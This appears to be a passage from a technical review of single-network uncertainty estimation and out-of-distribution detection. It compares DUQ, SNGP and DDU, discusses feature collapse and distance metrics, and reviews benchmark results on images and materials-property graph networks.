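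DUQ predicts faster than an ensemble of five networks but takes almost as long to train. One training pass through the CIFAR-10 data took 103 seconds for DUQ, 105 for the ensemble and 21 for a single ordinary network.

DUQ scales badly. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ at first failed to produce a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The paper attributes this to the gradient penalty, but even with a different constraint, training needed carefully chosen settings. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) also reports failing to train DUQ on CIFAR-100, and attributes this to centroids that become noisy when there are many classes with few examples each.

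### SNGP and spectral normalisation

The *spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process* (SNGP) constrains the weights instead of the gradient. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) first argues that a classifier needs to measure distance. Labels could follow any distribution outside the region covered by the training data, so a classifier minimises its worst-case loss by using its learned prediction inside that region and giving every class equal probability outside it. To do this, it must estimate whether an input is inside the region, which an ordinary last layer does not do.

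The first of SNGP's two parts replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process on the learned features, so its variance grows with distance from the training features. The approximation uses 1,024 random cosine functions of the features to turn the Gaussian process into a linear model whose variance has a simple formula. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, emphasizes that the aim is a practical baseline rather than a closer approximation of the exact Gaussian process.

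The second part, *spectral normalisation*, limits how much each layer can stretch distances. After every training step, the algorithm estimates the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. If the estimate exceeds a chosen limit c, the algorithm scales the matrix down to bring it to c.

This limit alone gives only an upper bound. The lower bound comes from *residual connections*, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most α < 1, it can cancel at most a fraction α of the distance between two inputs. The block therefore multiplies distances by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α.

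These factors multiply from block to block. With 12 blocks and α = 0.1, the bounds are L₁ = 0.28 and L₂ = 3.1, a ratio of about 11. With α = 0.5, they are 0.00024 and 130, a ratio of more than 500,000, so the guarantee is almost useless in practice. Liu and colleagues leave c adjustable because other parts of the network, such as dropout, also rescale distances. If α exceeds 1, the theorem gives no lower bound.

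Each part was tested alone on the same network design to find out which one helps. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for OOD detection, which, unlike the AUROC, depends on the share of OOD inputs in the test set.

| Network | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs house numbers | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.882 | 0.745 |
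| Spectral normalisation only | 0.974 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
| Gaussian process only | 0.976 | 0.887 | 0.876 | 0.746 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.923 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.780 |

When the model was trained on CIFAR-100, neither part helped alone, but together they beat the ensemble. This fits the theory that the features have to preserve distance and the output layer has to use it. With CIFAR-10, however, each part alone gave a large share of the improvement. The combination also did best at recognising requests outside the scope of a digital assistant, with an AUROC of 0.969 against 0.897 for an ordinary language model classifier.

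### DDU and class-wise densities

Mukhoti and colleagues' method, *deep deterministic uncertainty* (DDU), keeps spectral normalisation and residual connections but drops the special output layer. They train an ordinary classifier, then fit a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance matrix to the features of each class. Low density under the resulting mixture indicates epistemic uncertainty, and high entropy of the class probabilities indicates aleatoric uncertainty.

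DUQ cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because an ambiguous input between two centroids gets a low kernel value K_c for both classes, just like an input far from every centroid.

The table compares the methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10 by their AUROC, averaged over 25 runs. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
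|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of class probabilities | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU did at least as well as DUQ and SNGP without a distance-based output layer, and it was as accurate as the ordinary classifier. In this comparison, SNGP was slightly worse than class-probability entropy at detecting house numbers, although it had been far better than the ordinary classifier in Liu and colleagues' own test. The two groups used different measures of success and computed SNGP's uncertainty differently, so the size of SNGP's advantage is uncertain.

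### Constraint or architecture?

These results do not show how much of DDU's success comes from the constraint. Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate feature collapse by comparing a network that has both residual connections and spectral normalisation with two older designs that have neither. The first network separates handwritten digits from clothing better, but either difference could explain the result. Liu and colleagues' ablation is better evidence for the constraint because it compares networks with the same architecture, but those networks, unlike DDU, have a Gaussian-process output layer.

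If the constraint prevents collapse, strengthening it should improve the uncertainty estimates, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this by training networks on handwritten digits with constraints of various strengths, then rotating the test images by up to 180 degrees. They measured how well each uncertainty score ranked wrong predictions above correct ones. Stronger gradient penalties made DUQ worse, with a correlation of −0.83. The correlations for DDU and SNGP were weaker, with absolute values of 0.30 and 0.58. The only method to show a clear benefit used a different kind of constraint, which requires the network to reconstruct the input from its features. This preserves information about the input without fixing any distance.

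Jimenez and Katzfuss avoid the constraint by taking features from a layer where collapse has not yet happened. For each layer of a trained network, they compute the share of feature variance that lies within classes. Among the layers where this share is above 0.2, they choose the one where assigning inputs to the nearest class mean is most accurate. They then compress that layer's activations and fit an existing method, such as a Gaussian process or a Gaussian mixture, to the result.

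They report that this works at least as well as retraining with spectral normalisation. It also allowed VGG-16, an older network without residual connections, to perform as well as a residual network trained with spectral normalisation. An unconstrained network can thus contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs even if its penultimate layer has lost it.

Their measure can still miss feature collapse because it uses only examples from the training classes. In the two-feature example, the within-class share is 0.68 for the original inputs and 0.36 for the embedding that drops x₂. Both pass the cutoff of 0.2, although the embedding retains no information about the unusual feature.

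### Which distance the constraint preserves

The usefulness of the bi-Lipschitz condition depends on its input distance d. Liu and colleagues assume a distance that reflects meaning, such as the similarity of two sentences. Spectral normalisation, however, limits changes in Euclidean distance, which for images is the distance between pixel values.

A strict lower bound on feature distance, set by pixel distance, conflicts with the reason for using learned features. In the earlier example of striped pixels, shifting the pattern by one pixel moved it farther from the original than replacing it with plain grey did. A useful classifier gives the shifted pattern nearly the same features as the original, but the bound prevents this. Insensitivity to irrelevant changes helps a network recognise a cat anywhere in a photograph, but it can become feature collapse when the discarded change matters.

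Postels and colleagues suspect that stronger constraints did not reliably help because Euclidean distance means little for high-dimensional data such as images. They did not test this explanation by substituting a better distance measure.

Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, argue that a small upper bound on the Lipschitz constant makes collapse worse. Their theorem shows that if the inputs are normally distributed, the outputs of a function with a smaller Lipschitz constant are guaranteed to lie closer to their mean. This means that features may shrink, but not that unfamiliar inputs become harder to tell apart from familiar ones, because halving every distance between features leaves the ranking of inputs by distance unchanged. Their alternative leaves out the constraint and describes each input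 by its similarity to a set of learned reference vectors, so it does not need residual connections.

### Predicting errors under distribution shift

Postels and colleagues tested whether these scores also predict errors. They corrupted test images with effects such as noise and blur at increasing strengths, and used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated wrong predictions from correct ones. They repeated the test on networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using corrupted photographs from the Cityscapes dataset and images from the CARLA driving simulator with changing sunlight and rain.

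| Uncertainty score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of class probabilities | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

DDU was worst on all four tests, and worse than chance on CARLA. Poor training does not explain this, since its networks were about as accurate as the others and the constrained methods were competitive at OOD detection. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only one of the single-network methods that consistently beats class-probability entropy, although it was marginally behind on CARLA. SNGP is also the only one that takes its uncertainty from the predicted class probabilities.

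One proposed explanation for DDU's result is that features contain much information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. For example, a street scene at dusk may have unusual features throughout, even though the network still labels the road correctly.

Part of the gap also comes from what the density score is meant to measure. Blurring an image destroys information, which raises aleatoric uncertainty, and DDU is designed to capture that with a separate entropy score. Density could therefore be a fair measure of epistemic uncertainty and still rank errors badly, so a user deciding which predictions to trust cannot rely on it alone.

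The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* repeats the warning that these single-network estimates depend heavily on architecture and training choices. It adds that they cannot represent epistemic uncertainty with several distinct peaks, as when the data support two very different explanations. The methods have changed little. Hofman and colleagues still use spectral normalisation for DDU and a gradient penalty for DUQ in their 2026 benchmark.

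### A loss that tightens classes

If compact classes cause feature collapse, making classes more compact should worsen OOD detection. Ray (2026) tested this in *Don't Collapse Your Features* using CenterLoss, a training term that pulls each example's features towards the centre of its class. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, removing CenterLoss raised the average AUROC over three OOD datasets from 0.9366 to 0.9483, while accuracy fell from 93.4% to 93.1%.

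The 0.0117 difference in average AUROC is weak evidence because it comes from one training run of each version. When Ray repeated the version with CenterLoss from five random starting points, its average AUROC ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448. The standard deviation was 0.0085, so the difference is not much larger than the variation between runs. Ray ran the version without CenterLoss only once.

The result for CIFAR-100 images is more convincing. The AUROC rose from 0.8955 to 0.9079, a gain of about three times the standard deviation between runs. Ray's final score comes from a small network that combines Mahalanobis distance with two other measures. The network's training data included house-number images, which complicates the house-number result, but no CIFAR-100 images.

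Ray suggests that CenterLoss squeezes the space between classes or distorts the covariance matrix. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with Ray's measurements, in which the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them rose from 2.5 to 7.5. Sun and colleagues found much better detection with supervised contrastive training, which also tightens classes. Class compactness alone therefore doesn't predict how well distance will work, because it doesn't determine where unfamiliar inputs land.

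## Tests in which distance in learned features fails

Unfamiliar inputs can have features close to those of the training data even when a network classifies well. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the CIFAR-10 classes for airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but Mahalanobis distance in its features detected photographs of dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The network could separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning features that distinguish cats from dogs.

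An AUROC near 0.5 can have several causes, and the AUROC alone is not enough to distinguish them. The network may have discarded the information that identifies the unfamiliar inputs. The features may still contain that information, but the distance measure may give it too little weight. Or the shift may not matter to the task, in which case a low anomaly score may correctly indicate low epistemic uncertainty.

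### Unusual features and a different distribution

Li and colleagues argue that distance scores measure the wrong thing. A distance measures whether an input's features are unusual for the training data, but the goal of OOD detection is to determine whether the input came from another distribution. The best score for that goal is the input's probability density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the training distribution. The training data contain no information about the OOD density.

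In one of their examples, inputs have a single feature. It is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for training inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. Ranking inputs by distance from the training mean gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking them by the feature's value, with larger values counted as more anomalous, gives 0.92. But if the OOD inputs had a mean of −2, ranking by distance would still give 0.86, while ranking by the feature's value would give 0.08. Distance is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know where OOD inputs will appear, though it does worse than a score designed for the shift that occurs.

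### Information missing from the features

To measure how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of OOD images, and tested it on held-out images. They call it an oracle because it learns from OOD examples, which an ordinary detector never has. They ran this test on two ResNets and two vision transformers, using three OOD datasets: Textures, iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals), and ImageNet-OOD (a near-OOD set). On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups.

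The oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC is strictly a limit only on linear detectors, though Li and colleagues describe it as an irreducible error for any feature-based detector. If the OOD features formed a ring around the training features, a linear classifier would do no better than chance, but distance from the centre would separate the groups perfectly. With hundreds of features a linear classifier is usually powerful, so the oracle is still a useful benchmark, but its error is only an estimate of the information missing from the features.

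Larger networks lose less information, but the improvement is slow. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to ViT-G/14, a large vision transformer trained without labels on 142 million images. The oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD fell slowly with scale and was still above 5% for the largest network. The best of six detection scores, which included plain and relative Mahalanobis distance, did worse than the oracle on every network. Scores based on the networks' outputs also made many errors. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the largest class probability missed 77% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 56% with ViT-G/14.

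Combining distance with the network's outputs cannot restore information that the features lack, because the network computes its outputs from those same features. Li and colleagues added normalised Mahalanobis and class-probability scores together. The sum beat both components for some networks on Textures, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features and class scores, did not consistently beat the simpler scores either.

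Training with examples of unfamiliar inputs can make a network keep more information, but only about inputs like those examples. In another of their experiments, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

An adversary may be able to exploit the same gaps by choosing inputs that the model gets wrong but whose features lie close to the training data.

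### Features that receive the wrong weight

Li and colleagues also estimated how much uninformative features hurt detection. They computed principal components from the ImageNet and OOD features together, kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, and chose the number that gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle, so their features contained useful information that was not reflected in the Mahalanobis distance computed from all the features.

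This selection requires OOD examples, which a real detector would not have. It also did not transfer between datasets. For one transformer, the 32 components chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to discount irrelevant directions using only the training data, improved detection with the ResNets but had little effect or made detection worse with the transformers.

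A covariance matrix that fits the training data better does not always improve OOD detection. With a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean. At each step, the Gaussian model fitted ordinary ImageNet features less well, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's test on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, however, whitening the features improved on Euclidean distance. Whether whitening helps therefore depends on both the network and the unfamiliar inputs.

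Different scores on the same features can also detect different anomalies. *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) trained a classifier on two crescent-shaped classes and tested it on three clusters of OOD points. Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean detected only the cluster far from all the training features. A second score, the error in reconstructing a point from principal components fitted to each class, detected two clusters. A third score, which checked whether a point's nearest neighbours belonged to different classes, detected the remaining cluster.

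Müller and Hein's test of SwinV2-B provides further evidence that the metric can cause the failure. Normalising the feature vectors to equal length nearly halved the share of NINCO images that Mahalanobis distance missed. This did not change the network, so its features must already have contained information that the original distance did not use.

### Near-OOD images and flawed benchmarks

NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are two test sets of images that resemble ImageNet's but belong to none of its classes. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes and ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 in 637. NINCO's creators inspected every image to make sure it contained no object from an ImageNet class.

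Such inspection matters because the benchmark counts it as an error when a detector correctly gives a low score to a mislabelled ordinary image. *In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, found that many detectors work better than earlier tests suggested once such images are removed. Even so, most could not be relied on with an arbitrary classifier, and many combinations of detector and classifier failed simple checks that the paper calls OOD unit tests.

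Kaur and colleagues show how much the choice of network can matter on near-OOD images. They trained three networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on four CIFAR-100 classes that look like CIFAR-10 classes: sea, road, bee and butterfly. The table gives the AUROC, and its last column is for a weighted combination of two distance-like scores and two measures of ambiguity between classes.

| Network | Mahalanobis distance | Largest class probability | Combination |
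|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.939 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.774 | 0.891 | 0.930 |
| DenseNet | 0.804 | 0.855 | 0.901 |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, Mahalanobis distance detected 38% of these images with the ResNet-34 and about 20% with the other two networks. The same images were easy to detect with networks trained on house numbers, where Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.97, so whether an image is near-OOD depends on the training set.

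In Kaur and colleagues' tests, the combination did better than either score alone, which conflicts with the weak results Li and colleagues got by adding two scores. One difference is that Kaur and colleagues fitted the weights on a small sample that included OOD images. They report similar results with adversarially altered training images instead, so access to OOD images may not explain the whole gain. Their tests also used far smaller images and fewer classes than ImageNet.

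*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) supports Li and colleagues' argument but identifies a different source of error. In the benchmark it examines, the OOD set included a class that the network had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper calls its finding complementary because changing the protocol can remove this flaw but cannot supply information that a network never learned. On different data, it also finds a gap between detectors with and without access to OOD labels.

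Pretraining can contaminate a test in the other direction. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, on which many image networks are pretrained, so those networks have already seen the supposedly unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks, using the largest class probability as the detection score. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K detected ImageNet-OOD much better than other networks with almost the same classification accuracy. The pretrained networks' high AUROC is therefore poor evidence that they would detect a class that was absent from pretraining too.

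### When more data removes the uncertainty

Li and colleagues extend their objection to epistemic uncertainty itself. More training data reduces the uncertainty in a model's parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty falls, even for OOD inputs. To show this, they fitted a linear classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks to the features of a ResNet-18 and approximated the uncertainty in its parameters. As they added training images, OOD detection got worse and approached that of a classifier with no parameter uncertainty. They conclude that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not solve OOD detection.

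This result depends on the type of model. A linear classifier has a fixed number of parameters, and enough ordinary images can determine all of them. Its uncertainty then disappears everywhere, just as a straight line fitted to two clusters leaves no uncertainty in the gap between them. In a Gaussian process with the squared-exponential kernel, however, the variance far from the data stays near its maximum no matter how many examples are added elsewhere, and the distance to the training data also stays large there.

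The experiment still shows that OOD detection results do not always match epistemic uncertainty. As with the straight line, a high distance score overestimates the uncertainty if the linear model is correct, but is a useful warning if the model is wrong.

### Distance in networks that predict material properties

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from classifiers, whose training encourages them to group features by class. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested distance scores on graph neural networks that predict a number instead. These networks represent a crystal as a set of atoms with links between neighbouring ones. Materials researchers use them to screen candidate materials, many of which are deliberately different from any known material.

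The benchmark covers five properties: refractive index, shear modulus (resistance to a change of shape), bulk modulus (resistance to compression), formation energy and vibration frequency. The datasets contain between 1,265 and 18,928 materials. For each property, Yu and colleagues trained four network designs with three random seeds each.

They created 15 shifts, each by splitting the materials into two groups with a simple rule. Six rules concern composition, such as whether a material contains oxygen, and nine concern crystal structure. They used the larger group as the training distribution and the smaller group as the OOD set. After dropping groups with fewer than 50 materials, they had 264 combinations of property, network and shift. They froze the networks and applied 15 detectors to the penultimate activations. The table gives the mean AUROC of five of the detectors and a supervised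 probe, over all 264 combinations and over the 153 in which the network's error was higher on the OOD materials.

| Score | Mean AUROC, all settings | Settings above 0.55 | Mean AUROC where error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the nearest training example | 0.531 | 13.5% | 0.549 |
| LOF | 0.526 | 13.1% | 0.542 |
| Mahalanobis distance to a Gaussian mixture | 0.513 | 8.5% | 0.526 |
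| Mean distance to 20 neighbours | 0.512 | 10.4% | 0.523 |
| Isolation forest | 0.502 | 7.4% | 0.509 |
| Linear probe trained with OOD labels | 0.543 | 16.4% | 0.565 |

Cosine similarity had the highest mean AUROC of the 15 detectors, but it was close to chance. Its AUROC was somewhat higher for shifts in composition (0.556) than for shifts in structure (0.515). At a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed 92.7% of OOD materials, while a random score would miss 95%.

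The cosine score gives the same ranking as nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1 on length-normalised features. The benchmark's scores with larger k also used length-normalised features. Mean AUROC fell from 0.531 at k = 1 to 0.512 at k = 20 and 0.508 at k = 50.

Yu and colleagues also got poor results outside these 15 shifts, when they tested nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distance on three kinds of split from an earlier materials benchmark, for two of the properties and two of the networks. The mean AUROC was between 0.498 and 0.547. In one of these tests, the OOD materials had rare values of the refractive index. The networks' mean error rose from 0.463 to 0.685, but the AUROC was 0.509 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.502 for Mahalanobis distance. A material with a rare refractive index need not have rare features, and neither distance detected this shift even though it clearly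 reduced accuracy.

### What supervised probes found

Yu and colleagues used cross-validated probes to test whether the frozen features contained any signal to detect. Like Li and colleagues' oracle, a probe is a classifier trained on the features with the OOD labels. The table gives the mean AUROC for each property.

| Property | Linear probe | Cosine score | Mean of 15 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
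| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.569 | 0.522 |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.560 | 0.524 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| Formation energy | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| Vibration frequency | 0.499 | 0.506 | 0.502 |

For refractive index and shear modulus, the probe found a signal that the average detector missed, which Yu and colleagues call a *method bottleneck*. For the other three properties, the probe did no better than chance, which they call an *encoder bottleneck*. Small neural networks trained as probes gave nearly the same results as linear ones, so the failures were not simply due to using a linear probe.

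The signal in the first two tasks was also concentrated in certain shifts. The linear probe was significantly better than chance in 16 of 56 settings for refractive index and 16 of 60 for shear modulus. Its AUROC was close to 1 in a few of these settings. Nearly all of those few separated materials by whether they contained oxygen or a halogen, such as chlorine.

The evidence for a method bottleneck is weaker when the probe is compared with the best detector, cosine similarity, instead of the average detector. On these two tasks, the probe beat the average detector by about 0.08 but cosine similarity by only 0.03 and 0.04. Yu and colleagues required a gap of at least 0.05 for a method bottleneck, and they acknowledge that both tasks would count as "mixed" if the probe were compared with the best detector. They also describe a group of settings in which the probe scored 0.7 to 1.0 and cosine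 similarity only 0.5 to 0.6. Because the average gap is small, either such settings are few or cosine similarity does better than the probe in others.

Yu and colleagues attribute the encoder bottleneck to the physics of each property. Refractive index depends strongly on which elements a material contains, so a network has to represent them. Bulk modulus depends mainly on average bond stiffness and density, so a network can predict it well while discarding details of composition and symmetry. As support, they compared elemental statistics, such as atomic radius, between the training and OOD materials. Even when these differed substantially, probes on the three encoder-bottleneck tasks stayed within 0.02 of chance. Distance computed from the elemental statistics themselves might have detected some of these shifts, but Yu and colleagues leave that test to future work.

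However, the published errors suggest that at least one of the shifted test sets does not match its definition. As defined, the rules for cubic crystals and for highly symmetric crystals both select space groups 195 to 230 in the standard numbering of crystal symmetries, so each network should have about the same errors under both. But for shear modulus, the error of a network called ALIGNN rose from 0.068 to 0.119 under the cubic rule and fell from 0.083 to 0.081 under the high-symmetry rule. The other three designs also had a large rise under the cubic rule and almost no change under the high-symmetry rule.

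In two of the three encoder-bottleneck tasks, the probes, detectors and prediction errors all look normal, as they would if the test set contained no real shift. The differences in elemental statistics are evidence that those tasks do include real shifts, but the discrepancy is a reason to check the splits before relying on results for individual settings.

### Detection, prediction error and abstention

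In 111 of the 264 settings, the networks were at least as accurate on the OOD materials as on ordinary ones. A score that doesn't flag these materials fails as an OOD detector, but that may not matter to a user who only wants to avoid bad predictions.

Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether the detectors worked better where the shift increased the error more. For each setting, they divided the mean error on OOD materials by the mean error on ordinary ones, then regressed each detector's AUROC on the logarithm of this ratio. In the 153 settings where the error rose, the log ratio explained 45% of the variance in AUROC for cosine similarity, 21% for Mahalanobis distance and 15% for the isolation forest. For cosine similarity, each doubling of the ratio was associated with an AUROC about 0.18 higher. Across all 264 settings, the log ratio explained 27% of the variance in cosine similarity's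 AUROC.

This is evidence that distance detects harmful shifts better than harmless ones, though the evidence has limits. The 153 settings are not independent, because four networks share each shift. A few shifts are far more damaging than the rest and may strongly influence the fitted line. For instance, removing halides from the shear-modulus training data raised ALIGNN's error on halides to 3.8 times its ordinary error, while most structural shifts changed the error by only a few per cent. The regression compares whole test sets, so it does not show that distance identifies the worst predictions within a test set. A user cannot compute the ratio in advance, because it requires the true values for the OOD materials.

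A separate test of selective prediction is closer to practical use. The system abstains first on the inputs with the highest anomaly scores, then on inputs with progressively lower scores. If the anomaly score is good, the mean error of the remaining predictions falls quickly. Yu and colleagues summarise the result over all abstention rates as a number that is 0 for random abstention and 1 for an oracle that removes the largest errors first. If random abstention gave an average error of 1.0 and the oracle 0.4, a value of 0.35 would correspond to an average error of 0.79.

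| Score | Mean effectiveness | Settings better than random |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel PCA reconstruction error | 0.37 | 99.2% |
| Mean distance to 10 neighbours | 0.36 | 93.4% |
| Isolation forest | 0.35 | 99.2% |
| LOF | 0.35 | 98.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance to a Gaussian mixture | 0.34 | 94.2% |
| Length of the feature vector | 0.14 | 69.3% |

The isolation forest's AUROC for detecting OOD materials was 0.502, close to chance, yet abstaining on the materials with its highest scores reduced the error about as much as using neighbour distance did. A score can therefore help predict error without identifying which materials came from the held-out group. This may be because both groups contain some unusual materials that are hard to predict.

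A detector can't realistically match the oracle's effectiveness of 1, because the oracle uses the actual size of each error, including any part due to chance, which no score computed beforehand can predict. If every prediction had random errors of the same typical size, even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would have an effectiveness of 0. The results also come from only one of the three random seeds and cover eight of the 15 detectors, leaving out cosine similarity, the best at detection.

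### Telling the causes apart

Comparing prediction errors with the probe results helps to separate the three causes, and suggests that Yu and colleagues' encoder-bottleneck category combines two of them. For bulk modulus and formation energy, every network design had almost equal average errors on OOD and ordinary materials. For example, ALIGNN's error on bulk modulus was 0.060 on ordinary materials and 0.061 on OOD ones. The networks therefore predicted these OOD materials about as well as ordinary ones without whatever information they had discarded.

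For vibration frequency, by contrast, average errors rose by about 9% to 14%, depending on the network, and some shifts raised them much more. When one network, SchNet, had to predict cubic crystals after training on the others, its error rose from 51.6 to 80.3. Yet no probe on any of the three encoder-bottleneck tasks had an AUROC above 0.629. This is the more dangerous combination, because the features give little sign that predictions have become worse. The vibration dataset is the smallest, with an average of 98 OOD materials per test, so its results are less certain than the others.

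| Probe | Distance score | Error on shifted inputs | Most likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well above chance | Much lower than the probe | Higher | Poor metric | Refractive index, some changes in composition |
| Near chance | Near chance | Higher | Information lost by the encoder | Vibration frequency, cubic crystals |
| Near chance | Near chance | Unchanged | Shift does not matter to the task | Bulk modulus, most shifts |

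The right response depends on why the distance fails. If the metric is poor, a user can try length normalisation, shrinkage or a different score on the same features. If the encoder has lost the information, no score on those features will help, but an earlier layer, the original inputs or a differently trained network might. If the shift doesn't affect accuracy, making the detector flag it would only add unnecessary abstentions. Telling these cases apart requires labelled examples of the shift, which users have only for changes they anticipate.
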